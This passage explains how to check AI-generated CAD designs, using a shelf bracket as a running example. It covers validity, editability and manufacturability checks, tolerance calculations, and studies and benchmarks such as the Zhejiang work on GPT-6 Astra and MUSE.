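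When the feedback came from calculations alone, the best four of seven models each produced a mesh for 96 of 97 design problems, and the other three did so for between 27% and 69%. All seven are older than the current leading models, so these success rates are less useful than the comparison between types of feedback. The four best models' results usually peaked after one revision and then got worse with calculated feedback alone, but more often kept improving into the second or third revision when the vision model's comments were added.

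The 99% success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a mesh counts as successful if it isn't empty and the code built it without an error, and the code can build only four kinds of part. The L-brackets are a particular concern for anyone designing a shelf bracket. The code makes each one from two boxes and puts both sets of triangles in one file without merging the solids. Each box is closed, so the file can pass a watertightness test even though nothing in it joins the two legs. The instructions for each revision also require the model to add rounded edges if there are none, whether or not the brief included them.

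de Curtò and colleagues also found a clear case of good looks without sound geometry. The vision model's average rating for one AI model, INTELLECT, rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds, the steepest rise of the seven. INTELLECT produced a mesh for only 29% of the problems in that set-up, the lowest share of all.

### The Zhejiang University study of GPT-6 Astra

The faulty models that GPT-6 Astra produced, described above, come from a study published in October 2026 by Zou and colleagues at Zhejiang University. They ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting and gave it a Linux server and web search. Astra had a single turn in a fresh conversation for each case, and the researchers then checked the results separately. The 55 main cases fell into six sets.

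| Task | Cases | Result | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of part | 12 | 12 correct | 2–4 min |
| Find holes, slots and other machined features | 6 | 3 fully correct | 24–121 min |
| Build parts from engineering drawings | 8 | All parts valid in 6 | 25–68 min |
| Design from a text description | 12 | 12 met the listed requirements, 11 valid | 23–197 min |
| Rebuild a part from pictures | 6 | Every solid valid, with errors in shape and size | 9–221 min |
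| Rebuild a STEP file as an editable model | 11 | 6 valid, of which 4 passed all ten edits | 1–112 min |

Astra got its perfect score for naming parts when it had a list of ten types to choose from. Without the list or web search, it recognised the spring and valve inside a pipe coupling but mistook the whole coupling for a check valve. When it looked for machined features, it counted two separate holes as one and took the outside of a cylinder for a hole, so it can't be relied on to check the screw holes in its own designs.

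Three of the eight drawing cases involved several parts, and only one set fit together. The parts of a vise overlapped. A six-cylinder engine lacked holes for its pipes and connectors. Astra also misread an upside-down 6 as a 9 in one of the engine's drawings and made a bolt head 9 mm thick. Chance seems to have played some part in these results. Astra left two small holes out of a simple bracket but included them in two more runs, one with most of the dimensions removed from the drawing and one without web search.

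The text designs show most clearly how a part can pass its checks and still not work. The researchers scored each design against a list of 8 to 12 requirements. A robot gripper met all 12 of its requirements, but it had a 0.1 mm gap between the motor shaft and the gear it was meant to turn, and no screw to fix them together, so the motor would have spun without reliably moving the fingers. An impeller met all ten of its requirements despite a gap between its main blades and the hub. Both designs also passed the validity test, because the gripper's shaft and gear were each valid solids and the impeller's blades were still attached lower down. The one invalid design, a six-legged robot, also met all of its requirements, even though three of its 907 solids were invalid.

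A design can meet every item on a requirements list and still fail in a way the list doesn't cover. The bracket's list might ask for a 100 mm arm, two 5 mm screw holes and a pocket that the arm slides into, and an arm that slides straight back out would meet all of these requirements. It helps to add a line for each joint stating what holds it together and which movements it has to prevent. Even then the list will miss something. Zou and colleagues found the faults in the gripper and the impeller by looking closely at the models.

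The count of 11 valid designs out of 12 also excludes the harder extra runs. Astra attempted two more elaborate machines, a radial engine and a small helicopter, and neither was fully valid. When the researchers repeated four of the complex designs without web search, two were valid, compared with three in the main runs.

Self-correction helped in some cases. Astra's first version of a V8 engine block met only one of 12 requirements, and after repeated revision it met them all. But error did not always fall from one version to the next. When Astra rebuilt a control-rod shaft from a STEP file, the root-mean-square distance from the original surface rose from 4.47 mm to 5.05 mm before falling to 0.53 mm. In a run without web search, the error for another engine block rose from 2.61 mm to 5.91 mm, then fell to 1.62 mm. Both final versions were closer to the originals than the first drafts were,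 but stopping partway could have left a part worse than the first draft.

A smaller error didn't guarantee a valid solid. In a gearbox cover's run without web search, the error fell from 10.02 mm to 0.61 mm, but two of the cover's three solids were still invalid. It is therefore sensible to keep every version and repeat all the tests on the one that goes to the manufacturer.

The study is small, and Zou and colleagues did not measure how much Astra's results vary when it repeats a task. Some of the reference models are public, so Astra may have been trained on them or found them online. The percentages could easily change with a different selection of parts. The kinds of failure are better established because they recur across several tasks. Complex text designs also took 97 minutes on average, which is a long wait for a designer who wants to compare several versions.

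### Why the part should survive an edit

Designs rarely reach a workshop unchanged. The supplier may stock different plate, the chosen process may need thicker walls, or the first sample may fit too tightly. If the model can't be edited to make these changes, somebody has to redraw the part or generate a new one.

Zou and colleagues tested editability on Astra's six valid rebuilt models, which covered all five simple parts, one of the three moderate parts and none of the three complex ones. They made ten edits to each model, changing one dimension at a time. An edit passed only if it took effect, related features updated to match, the solid stayed valid and the original could be restored. Of the 60 edits, 52 passed.

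The housing whose holes closed up was one of the simple parts, and it was a valid solid whose surface typically lay within 0.06 mm of the original. When the researchers increased the depth of its side section from 36 mm to 54 mm, the new material covered an existing hole opening, because nothing in the model made the hole move with the surface. The housing failed six of its ten edits. In another model, halving the diameter of a flange left the mounting holes outside its edge, so they vanished. A manufacturer working from either edited file could not tell that the part had ever had those holes.

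The bracket could fail in the same way. Suppose the program cuts the screw holes 5 mm deep because the arm is 5 mm thick. If somebody then thickens the arm to 8 mm, the holes stop 3 mm short of the far side. The solid is still valid and its overall dimensions are correct, but the Euler total changes from −2 to 2. Writing the program to cut through the whole arm, whatever its thickness, prevents the problem. The user can find such faults in advance by changing each important dimension up and down by a realistic amount, rebuilding the part and running the tests again.

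This kind of work is still hard for AI systems. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* requires models in the native format of the CAD program FreeCAD, with the steps that built them intact, and rejects finished shapes pasted in without a history. In 30 of its tasks, an AI system builds a part from text and then produces an edited version. The best of 13 systems, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 44% of the available marks. On five of the tasks, every system failed. The best score for rebuilding parts from engineering drawings was 85%, but those were different parts, so editing may not account for the whole gap.

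A perfect score on an editing task would not prove that the original design can be edited, because the system supplies both the original and the edited version and could build the second from scratch. The benchmark's developers state that their checks don't certify how a model will behave under future edits.

Editability matters much less for a bracket that somebody will print once and never change. A valid solid at the right size is enough, and an engineer can still move a face or change a hole by hand in a plain STEP file. Editability matters more if the bracket must come in three lengths, or if the manufacturing process and supplier are still undecided.

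## Checking the part against its manufacturing process

Whether a valid solid can be manufactured depends on the process, the machine, the material and the quantity. Spark erosion, which removes metal with electrical discharges, can produce a sharp internal corner that no milling cutter can. A long cutter can clear a pocket too deep for a short one, and aluminium allows deeper cuts than steel. Quantity matters because of set-up costs. A $5,000 mould adds $500 to the price of each bracket in a run of ten, but only 50 cents in a run of ten thousand. The bracket's brief specifies the material, aluminium, but not the process, machine or quantity.

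In *BenDFM*, Ballegeer and Benoit (2026) separate limits that follow from the shape alone, which hold everywhere, from limits that depend on a workshop's equipment. No milling machine can cut a sealed cavity inside a part, because the cutter can't get in. The maximum depth of a drilled hole, however, depends on which drills the workshop has. Software can test for the cavity from the design file alone, but it needs a list of tools to test the hole, and the result may not apply in another workshop. Ballegeer and Benoit also distinguish whether a part can be made from how much effort it takes, a distinction that many published design rules blur.

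### Milling

A milling cutter is round and spins, so it leaves a rounded corner wherever two walls of a pocket meet. The corner's radius can't be smaller than the cutter's, as *Design guide for CNC Milling* explains.

Suppose the AI tool has given the mounting block's pocket corners a 1 mm radius. The cutter can then be at most 2 mm wide, and since the pocket is 30 mm deep, it has to reach 15 times its own width. Long, thin cutters bend and vibrate. According to CNCCookbook, a cutter's stiffness rises with the fourth power of its diameter and falls with the cube of its length. If the corner radius were 4 mm, an 8 mm cutter could cut the pocket, reaching only 3.75 times its width. At the same length, it would be 4⁴, or 256, times as stiff as the 2 mm cutter.

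An 8 mm cutter needs an opening at least 8 mm wide, though, and the arm is only 5 mm thick. A pocket that fits this arm closely has room for a 5 mm cutter at most, which gives a corner radius of about 2.5 mm and a ratio of 6:1. Reaching 3.75:1 requires a wider pocket, and a thicker arm to keep the fit close. This is another reason to prefer the 8 mm arm, which came last on most of the similarity measures.

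Published limits differ on whether 15:1 is too deep. Dassault Systèmes' *CNC Milling Finishing and Design Guidelines* sets the maximum depth at 5 times the cutter's diameter in steel, 10 times in aluminium and 15 times in plastics. CNCCookbook recommends 3 times. Alibre considers special tooling essential beyond 6 times, but also mentions cutting 35 cm deep with a 1-inch cutter, which is nearly 14 times. 3ERP's *Design for CNC machining restrictions considerations* instead recommends a corner radius of at least a third of the depth. The table applies these limits to a 30 mm pocket.

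| Guideline | Narrowest cutter | Smallest corner radius |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault Systèmes, plastics | 2 mm | 1 mm |
| Dassault Systèmes, aluminium | 3 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Alibre, without special tooling | 5 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Dassault Systèmes, steel | 6 mm | 3 mm |
| CNCCookbook | 10 mm | 5 mm |
| 3ERP | 20 mm | 10 mm |

For an aluminium block, the smallest acceptable corner radius ranges from 1.5 mm to 10 mm, depending on the guideline. Some of these figures are probably limits on what can be machined at all, and others on what can be machined cheaply. Five Flute's *CNC machining DFM design guidelines for milled parts* calls most such depth limits arbitrary and suggests extended-reach cutters for going beyond them. The 1 mm corner fails every guideline that could apply to aluminium, so the generated block needs changing whichever one the user picks. The 2.5 mm corner passes two and fails two,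 so only the workshop can say whether it is acceptable.

The workshop may also round sharp internal corners without asking. JLCCNC's *CNC Machining Design Guideline* warns that the company does this unless the customer gives other instructions, using radii from its own table that depend on the corner's depth. The arm's square edges might then not fit into the pocket. Where a part needs a square corner, 3ERP suggests an undercut, a small extra notch that makes room for the mating edge.

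Software tests whether a cutter can get to a surface in two stages. The first is visibility. From each point, the software casts a ray in the direction the cutter would come from and looks for anything in the way. Seen from above, the floor of the pocket passes. But the cutter sits in a holder much wider than itself, and the holder may hit the block before the tip reaches the floor. *MillBill* (2026), which presents a system for planning and simulating milling, therefore adds a test of reach. A visible point at height $z$ is reachable only if some cutter $t$ satisfies

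$$\max_{\text{within }\rho_t} H - z \le L_t$$

where $H$ is the height of the part's top surface, $L_t$ is the cutter's usable length and $\rho_t$ is how far the holder sticks out beyond the cutter's side. The rim of the bracket's pocket is 30 mm above the floor, so any cutter with less than 30 mm of usable length fails. Passing doesn't guarantee access, because the formula is a simplification that can accept places where the holder would still collide.

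Cutting a part from one direction is rarely enough. In *MillBill*'s tests, 90 of the 100 parts needed cutting from more than one side. When the system cut every part from the top only, an average of 66% of the surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

Walls have a minimum thickness because a thin wall is less stiff and vibrates as the cutter passes. To measure thickness, software picks many points on the surface and casts a ray from each one straight through the material to the other side. In the arm with a screw hole 0.1 mm from its edge, a ray from the near side of the hole travels 0.1 mm and a ray from the far side travels 14.9 mm, so a sparse set of points could easily miss the fault. The rays go in the wrong direction if the faces don't point outwards, which is one reason to run the validity tests first.

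### Moulding and casting

Injection moulding forces molten plastic into a steel mould, and die casting does much the same with aluminium. The mould then has to separate from the part. If the pocket's walls were exactly parallel, they would scrape along the steel core that formed them for all 30 mm, and the metal grips the core as it cools and shrinks. A slight taper, called draft, frees the walls as soon as the core moves. For a face that points in direction $n$, formed by a piece of the mould that withdraws in direction $p$ (both of length 1), the draft angle is

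$$\arcsin(n\cdot p)$$

A wall parallel to the direction of withdrawal has an angle of 0°. A negative angle means that the part hooks over that piece of the mould and can't come free unless the mould has an extra piece that slides out sideways. A face that tilts the right way can still be trapped under a ledge. Casting a ray from the face in direction $p$ detects this, as it does for a milling cutter.

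Designers commonly start with 1° or 2° of draft. At 1°, each wall of the pocket leans by 30 mm × tan 1°, or 0.52 mm, so the pocket is about 1 mm wider at the mouth than at the floor. An arm that fitted at the bottom would be loose at the top. The manufacturer might well cast the block with a rough pocket and mill it to size, and then the limits on cutters would apply again.

Parts made from molten material also need fairly even walls. Very thin sections can solidify before the mould is full. Thick sections cool last and shrink after everything around them has set, which leaves dents on the surface or voids inside. The ray test for wall thickness can check for both problems if it has a maximum and a permitted variation as well as a minimum. If the 5 mm pocket is in the middle of the 40 mm block, it has 17.5 mm of solid metal on either side, which is convenient for milling but makes a poor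 casting. A foundry would probably want the block hollowed out and stiffened with ribs.

### Sheet-metal bending

Someone could also make the bracket without the block, by cutting a strip from 5 mm aluminium sheet and bending it into an L. The usual machine for bending is a press brake, in which a punch pushes the sheet into a channel in a lower tool called a die.

Bending stretches the outside of the sheet and compresses the inside. If the bend is too tight, the outside cracks. The minimum radius depends on the alloy and how it was hardened. Ballegeer and Benoit generated 20,000 virtual sheet-metal parts with dimensions chosen to reflect industrial practice, and gave them inside radii of 1 to 1.5 times the thickness, which would be 5 to 7.5 mm for the bracket. Where a bend covers only part of an edge, the designer adds small cuts called reliefs at the ends of the bend so that the sheet doesn't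 tear.

The stretching also affects how long the flat strip has to be. The length that the bend itself uses up, called the bend allowance, is

$$BA=\frac{\pi}{180}\,\theta\,(r+Kt)$$

for a bend of $\theta$ degrees with inside radius $r$ in a sheet of thickness $t$. $K$ depends on the material and typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A 90° bend with a 5 mm radius in the 5 mm strip therefore uses between 10.2 and 11.8 mm. Guessing $K$ badly can put the finished bracket out by more than a millimetre, and an AI-generated solid says nothing about which value to use.

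Complicated parts need two more tests. The first uses software to unfold the part into its flat pattern. If two areas of the pattern overlap, nobody can cut the part from one sheet. The second test checks whether the part would collide with the tools during bending. Ballegeer and Benoit's simulation moves through each bend in steps of 5°, with the tools at the left, centre and right of the bend line. It records a collision only if one occurs at some step in all three positions. It also includes the areas of the sheet that have not yet been bent, since these can hit the die. A simple L passes both tests easily, but a narrow U might fail the second because the punch has to fit between its legs.

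### 3D printing

The most common desktop printers lay down melted plastic in layers, a process called fused deposition modelling (FDM). Each layer has to rest on the one below. For this reason, as George, Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsCAD*, explain, downward-facing surfaces that tilt more than about 45° from vertical are hard to print without temporary supports. If $b$ is the build direction, normally straight up, a face needs support when

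$$n\cdot b<-\cos 45^\circ\approx-0.71$$

A vertical wall scores 0 and a flat ceiling scores −1. The underside of the part also scores −1, but it rests on the printer's bed, so the software has to leave it out. Curved faces need testing at many points. If the arm is printed on its long edge, the screw holes lie on their sides, and only the top quarter of each hole's wall fails. (The formula printed in *AgentsCAD* would flag only faces that point straight up. This is presumably a misprint, since the system did find downward-facing surfaces.)

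The mounting block that failed the milling check can pass the printing check. If it is printed with the pocket opening upwards, the pocket's walls are vertical and no surface above the bed faces down. The pocket's depth hardly matters, because the printer builds the walls around it and no tool has to reach in. A common 0.4 mm nozzle can also follow a 1 mm corner. If the block is printed upside down, the pocket's floor becomes a ceiling and breaks the 45° rule, although many printers can bridge a 5 mm gap without support.

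But this block would be plastic, and the brief asks for aluminium. Printing aluminium usually means melting metal powder with a laser, on a much more expensive machine with its own limits on overhangs and wall thickness. Anyone who reports that a part "passes for printing" should therefore name the printer and material.

### Fixed rules and their weaknesses

All the tests above use fixed rules, which identify the specific fault and need no training data. But Ballegeer and Benoit describe rule-based systems as rigid, expensive to maintain and poor at handling unfamiliar shapes. They also cite interviews with sheet-metal designers, who reported that usually only the manufacturing department had such tools.

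The limits set in the rules can matter more than the software that checks them. The generic rules that Singh and colleagues used allow walls of 1 mm and holes up to eight times as deep as they are wide. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*, Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini (2026) describe a test part with a 1 mm wall and a hole 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep. Both features would pass the generic rules, but when the researchers made a version with the 1 mm wall, it came out too distorted to use. Their own, stricter rules also reject the hole, although they concede that it is technically possible to drill.

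Better rules would use more than one dimension at a time. A 1 mm wall that is 2 mm high is much stiffer than one that is 20 mm high, but a rule that sets only a minimum thickness would either accept both or reject both.

### Classifiers that learn the rules

Some researchers train a model to judge manufacturability instead. Ideally it would learn from a factory's successes and failures, but factories mostly keep files of parts they have made and rarely archive rejected designs. Ballegeer and Benoit argue that a model trained on those files therefore has no examples of failure to learn from. They mention a notable exception, a 2022 study that used records deliberately including failures to predict whether a factory could coat sheet-metal parts.

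Most researchers therefore generate their own examples and label them with a rule or a simulation. The table covers three of these classifiers, including the one in *DeepMill* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and two systems built around language models. None of the five takes its correct answers from real production.

| System | Source of the right answers | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deylami and colleagues | Their own design-rule script | 100,000 synthetic blocks for each of three tasks | 98%, 96% and 90% of blocks correct |
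| Zhong and colleagues | A collision calculation | About 5,000 CAD shapes for training | 95% of surface points correct |
| Ballegeer and Benoit | Simulated bending with one punch and die | 20,000 synthetic parts | 76% correct on tool collisions, 82% on overlaps |
| George and colleagues | The 45° rule | One part described in detail | Both overhangs resolved |
| *MillBill* | Simulated cutting | 100 parts from a public library | 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm |

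Deylami and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection where an ordinary neural network learns a single number. Users can plot the curves to see how a dimension affects the result. The network's input is a list of dimensions and tolerances, not the shape itself. Each part is a rectangular block with one drilled hole, one milled pocket, or both. The researchers labelled the blocks with a script that checked standard design rules and whether a suitable cutter is on sale, and they deliberately set half the examples close to the limits.

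The main measure was AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen good design above a randomly chosen bad one. It was 0.99 for holes, 0.98 for pockets and 0.94 for blocks with both. In the combined task, the network passed 14% of the bad designs and rejected 7% of the good ones.

Those error rates are a bigger problem when most designs are bad. In the test set, half were good. If an AI tool produced 100 blocks and only 20 could be made, the network would, at the same error rates, pass about 19 of the good blocks and 11 of the 80 bad ones. More than a third of the approved designs would then be impossible to make.

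In the case study, the first design had sharp pocket corners, a thin wall and a hole that was too deep, and the network estimated a 0.004 probability that it could be manufactured. The researchers then fixed one fault at a time.

| Change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004 |
| Round the pocket's corners to a 2.5 mm radius | 0.022 |
| Increase the radius to 5 mm, so that a wider cutter can reach the floor | 0.132 |
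| Move the pocket to thicken the wall from 1 mm to 7 mm | 0.130 |
| Shorten the hole from 30 mm to 20 mm | 0.769 |

Thickening the wall fixed the fault that had ruined the physical part, yet the probability went down slightly. This makes some sense, because one broken rule is enough to fail a design, and the hole was still too deep. The probability is therefore a poor guide to progress. A rule checker could have listed all the faults at the start. The final design was made successfully, which is good evidence for the rules behind the labels, but the network seems to offer little to someone who already has the script.

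A learned model makes more sense when the original calculation is slow. Zhong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which parts of a surface a cutter can't reach. To label the training data, they used a geometric method that tested a ball-ended cutter from 150 directions at each point and marked the point as inaccessible if the cutter collided every time. On complex shapes, this took 137 seconds on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for the network. At those speeds, checking a thousand generated designs would take about 38 hours with the geometric method and 40 seconds with the network.

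The network is less accurate than the full calculation. It was correct for 96% of points on ordinary CAD shapes but only 90.5% on the complex ones, where the time saving matters most. Most of the errors lay near the boundaries of inaccessible regions. The network also predicts which surfaces are in the way, which is often what a designer needs to know. It would be sensible to use the network while sorting or editing designs, then run the full calculation on the one that goes to the workshop. *Deep Neural Implicit Representation of Accessibility for Multi-Axis Manufacturing* (2024) saves time in another way, by training a network on the collisions for one part, then retraining it more quickly when the shape changes a little.

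Ballegeer and Benoit's results are the weakest of the three, and probably the most realistic about how hard the problem is. The better of their two models scored 76% on tool collisions, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are based on a single punch and die and on the order in which the simulation made the bends, so some parts labeled "impossible" might be easy to make with different tools or in a different order. The model scored 82% on overlaps in the flat pattern, but if the bends are known, software can unfold the part and check for overlaps directly.

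### Agents that propose changes

A language model can suggest how to fix the part, which neither a rule nor a classifier does. In George and colleagues' system, ordinary code reads a STEP file and finds the overhangs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then proposes changes, more code carries them out, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks pictures of the result. Both models are well behind the current ones.

The one example reported in detail is a birdhouse with two round holes, both of which broke the 45° rule. The system laid the birdhouse on its side, so that one hole ran vertically and needed no support. It then gave the other hole a teardrop shape, which replaces the flat top of the circle with two steep slopes. A recheck found no remaining overhangs. Another part of the system had overruled the language model's choice of which side to lay down. GPT-4o couldn't judge the wall thickness from the pictures,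 but a ray test measures it directly.

George and colleagues also tried leaving out the tools that calculate rotations. The language model then confidently proposed wrong angles, such as +45° instead of −30°. With the tools, these errors disappeared in all their test cases. This shows that the approach can work, but not how often, because they don't report a success rate over a larger set of parts. The system can also label faces as features such as pockets and chamfers with 85% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure whether the features can be made.

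*MillBill* reports much better results and points to the same division of labour. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses the operations, cutters and cutting speeds. Ordinary code works out the cutter's path, simulates the cutting and reports any errors back. With this setup, an average of 97.4% of the surface was within 0.1 mm of the design across the 100 parts. Replacing the language model with a standard plan still gave 97.0%. When Qwen had to write the geometry and path code itself, the figure was 7.9% on the 82 parts that could be scored, worse than leaving the metal uncut (10.6%).

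A stronger model narrows the gap. GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code, reached 94.3% at a tolerance of 0.1 mm and slightly outscored *MillBill* at 0.05 mm, 90.2% to 89.3%. Astra had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator, while *MillBill* could make up to three attempts. But *MillBill*'s first attempts alone averaged 95.6%, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole difference at 0.1 mm.

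These percentages are weak evidence that an AI-generated part can be machined, because the test excluded any part with more than 0.5% of its waste material out of reach. It measured how well the systems plan the cutting of parts that were already machinable. As with the similarity scores, an average can also hide the one missed corner that stops the arm from going into its pocket. The simulation leaves out clamping, bending of the cutter, vibration and wear. A 2 mm cutter in a 30 mm pocket is risky because it can bend, so a simulated pass would not prove that the bracket's block can be machined. *MillBill*'s list of features that no cutter can reach is more useful, because a user could send it back to the generator.

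### Why circuit boards and chips are easier to check

Electronics manufacturers give designers rules that software can read, which mechanical engineers mostly lack. A chip factory supplies a file of design rules for each of its processes, with limits such as the minimum width of a wire, the gap between wires, and how far one layer must overlap another. The customer's software checks the whole layout against these rules, a step called design rule checking. The factory will normally not accept a layout until it passes or the two sides have agreed on exceptions. Circuit-board makers publish shorter lists, with limits such as the narrowest copper track and the smallest drilled hole, which designers can load into their software. Design rule checking shows that the factory can make the pattern, but engineers need separate checks to show that the circuit is the right one.

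Rule checking works for chips and circuit boards partly because they are stacks of flat patterns, so many of the rules concern widths, gaps and overlaps. The factory has also fixed its process before the customer starts drawing. A bracket, by contrast, can take any three-dimensional shape, and its designer may not yet have chosen a workshop or decided between milling, casting and bending. Even two workshops with the same milling machine may have different cutters and clamps. Much of what workshops know about their own limits is commercially valuable or has never been written down.

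In lecture slides on mechanical assembly, Whitney (2006) argues that a "digital", plug-in approach won't work for mechanical products because several physical effects always act at once. A thin wall in a shelf bracket, for example, may vibrate when machined, cool too quickly when moulded and bend under the shelf's load. These effects depend on the rest of the part, so no single minimum thickness covers them all. Some generators avoid part of the problem by producing only shapes that obey a given process's rules, but somebody still has to supply those rules.

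Laser cutting is a mechanical process, but it is closer to electronics because it also works on flat patterns. *FabDreamer* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns pictures into layered wooden scenes. Before cutting, an AI agent looks for unattached pieces and features too thin to survive. The researchers added this step after experts pointed out that an earlier version exported designs without checking whether they would hold together. When six practitioners from different fields tried the new version, the agent could handle limits visible in the geometry, but the practitioners still had to supply knowledge of the materials.

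Many online machining and printing services now check uploaded files automatically, so customers can find some violations of the manufacturer's design rules without seeing the rules themselves. Customers learn about other limits only when the manufacturer looks at the part. Before redrawing the mounting block, it would be most useful to ask the workshop which of its cutters have at least 30 mm of usable length and what corner radius they would leave.

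## Checking that the parts fit and can be assembled

Even if a workshop makes the bracket's arm and mounting block exactly as drawn, the two parts may not fit together. The risk grows with the number of parts. In 2016 Airbus unveiled a generatively designed aircraft partition that was 50% lighter but beyond the capacity of the 3D printers of the time, so it made the prototype in 122 parts and fastened them together. Raines, Barton and Hicks report in *Generative Design as a Configuration Problem* that Airbus later dropped the approach because of the manufacturing cost.

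Raines and colleagues count an assembly as valid only if all its parts are connected, none intersect, and every joint is physically possible. Someone checking an AI-generated design also needs to know whether the right parts are present, whether they still fit once tolerances are included, and whether there is any order in which a person could put them together.

### Parts, overlaps and joints

The first check is again to count the solids. The bracket's file should contain two, not counting screws. If a generator has merged the arm and the block, the picture looks the same, but there is no gap to measure and no separate arm for the workshop to cut. A correct count doesn't guarantee the right parts, since a file with two arms and no block also contains two solids. Software therefore also has to compare the size and position of each solid with a parts list.

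It then computes the overlapping volume of each pair of parts. Suppose the pocket measures 20.1 × 5.1 mm, which leaves 0.05 mm on each side of the arm. The arm's square edges still run into the rounded corners that a 5 mm cutter leaves. Measuring only between the flat sides would miss this overlap of about 135 mm³. Rounding the arm's edges to match the corners would remove it.

Some overlaps between parts are deliberate. A press fit works because the pin is slightly bigger than its hole, and CAD models often show a threaded screw as a plain cylinder that cuts into the surrounding metal. *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates assemblies from text and allows overlaps between meshing gears, press-fitted parts and threads. Any other overlap above a set volume counts as a clash. The permitted overlaps have no size limit, so a pin far too wide for its hole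 could pass this test.

The same system checks the joints. Each part comes with a list of connection points, such as a hole or a flat face, and the software confirms that each one exists at the listed place on the solid. It then traces the connections to find any part that isn't attached to the rest, and works out how the parts can still move. For the bracket, those movements would include the arm sliding back out of its pocket.

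Whether a gap is a fault depends on the joint. A 0.1 mm gap lets the arm slide into its pocket, but a gap of the same size in GPT-6 Astra's robot gripper disconnected the motor from the gear.

Dong and colleagues tested their system on 120 text descriptions. It produced working files for 107 of them and kept the intended assembly structure in 105. Claude Opus 4.8, writing CAD code directly, produced 102 working files but kept the structure in only one. The gap may be exaggerated, because an AI judge scored the structure by reading the code, and the system's code names its parts and joints explicitly. Dong and colleagues also call the system's output "production-ready", but in a narrow sense that excludes tolerance analysis.

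### Whether the gap survives the tolerances

Suppose the model shows an arm 20.0 mm wide in a pocket 20.1 mm wide, and the workshop can hold each dimension to within 0.1 mm. The clearance on screen is 0.1 mm. For a pocket of width $W$ and an arm of width $A$, with tolerances $t_W$ and $t_A$, the real clearance can be anywhere in the range

$$(W-A)\pm(t_W+t_A)$$

For the bracket, the clearance is 0.1 ± 0.2 mm, or −0.1 to +0.3 mm. The widest permitted arm (20.1 mm) would jam in the narrowest permitted pocket (20.0 mm), even though both parts would pass inspection.

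This worst-case calculation is pessimistic about a large batch, because few pairs combine the widest arm with the narrowest pocket. The usual alternative is the root-sum-square estimate:

$$(W-A)\pm\sqrt{t_W^2+t_A^2}$$

The formula gives 0.1 ± 0.14 mm, or about −0.04 to +0.24 mm. It assumes that the two widths vary independently around their stated values. If the widths also follow a bell curve, with the tolerance at three standard deviations, about 1.7% of pairs jam. If every width within tolerance is equally likely, 12.5% do. A worn cutter would cause more jams because it leaves every pocket a little narrow.

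The gap between the two methods grows as more dimensions add up. Ten parts stacked in a row, each with a tolerance of 0.1 mm, could be out by 1 mm in the worst case but only about 0.32 mm by the root-sum-square estimate. That estimate suits a production run, where the manufacturer can set aside an occasional pair that doesn't fit. Someone ordering a single bracket should use the worst case, or ask the workshop to measure the arm before cutting the pocket.

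The table compares three possible repairs with the original design.

| Pocket width | Tolerance on each part | Worst-case clearance | Root-sum-square estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 mm (original) | ±0.1 mm | −0.1 to +0.3 mm | −0.04 to +0.24 mm |
| 20.2 mm | ±0.1 mm | 0 to 0.4 mm | 0.06 to 0.34 mm |
| 20.3 mm | ±0.1 mm | 0.1 to 0.5 mm | 0.16 to 0.44 mm |
| 20.1 mm | ±0.05 mm | 0 to 0.2 mm | 0.03 to 0.17 mm |

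Only the 20.3 mm pocket guarantees a gap, but the fit may be loose. With 0.5 mm of play in a pocket 30 mm deep, a point on the arm 100 mm from the opening can move about 1.7 mm either way, compared with 1 mm for the loosest pair in the original design. If that much movement matters, the workshop can work to tighter tolerances, usually at a higher price.

Changing the manufacturing process can make a bigger difference than any of these repairs. *MUSE* lists typical precision as ±0.05 to ±0.10 mm for CNC milling and ±0.10 to ±0.50 mm for 3D printing. At ±0.50 mm, the pocket would have to be 21.0 mm wide to guarantee that every arm fits.

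The arm's 5 mm thickness needs the same calculation. A slightly bent arm can also jam even if its width is within tolerance everywhere.

### The MUSE benchmark

*MUSE* applies most of these checks to AI-generated designs. Its 106 test designs include chairs, tables and business card holders. Professional designers built the original models, Claude Opus 4.7 created variations, and human experts reviewed the specifications.

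Each design comes with an assembly graph, in which every part is a labelled point and every joint is a line between two points. The line records the type of joint and, where relevant, the intended clearance and its permitted range. The bracket's graph would have two points, "arm" and "block", and one line for an interlocking joint with 0.3 mm of clearance. An AI model receives the graph and a written description, and has one attempt at writing a CadQuery program. The result then goes through five checks:

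1. Code: the program runs and exports a STEP file that isn't empty.
2. Geometry: every solid is valid, and no two parts overlap.
3. Structure: software matches the solids to the reference parts by relative position, dimensions and number of faces, and leaves doubtful ones unmatched.
4. Interface: software works out which parts connect, what type of joint they form and how much clearance they have.
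5. Function: an AI model looks at engineering drawings of the design and judges whether it would serve its purpose and stay stable.

To measure a clearance, the software searches the STEP file for a joint in which four flat walls of one part face four flat walls of another, as in a mortise and tenon. The gap on each side is

$$g=(c_r-c_m)\cdot n$$

where $c_m$ is the centre of the inner part's face, $c_r$ is the centre of the facing wall, and $n$ is the direction in which the inner face points. Adding the gaps on opposite sides gives the total clearance. If the arm sits off-centre, with gaps of 0.02 mm and 0.08 mm, the total is still 0.1 mm. It would also be 0.1 mm if the arm cut 0.05 mm into one wall and stood 0.15 mm from the other, so the separate overlap check is essential. The method can't measure a round shaft in a round hole, which has no flat walls.

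The table shows results for six of the 16 models. The scores for parts, connections and joint types are F1 scores, which fall when something is missing or something extra appears.

| Model | Program ran | Valid geometry | Parts | Connections | Joint types | Average clearance error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 74% | 0.33 mm | 57.55% |
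| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 66% | 69% | 59% | 49% | 0.48 mm | 34.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 58% | 64% | 48% | 33% | 0.31 mm | 23.58% |
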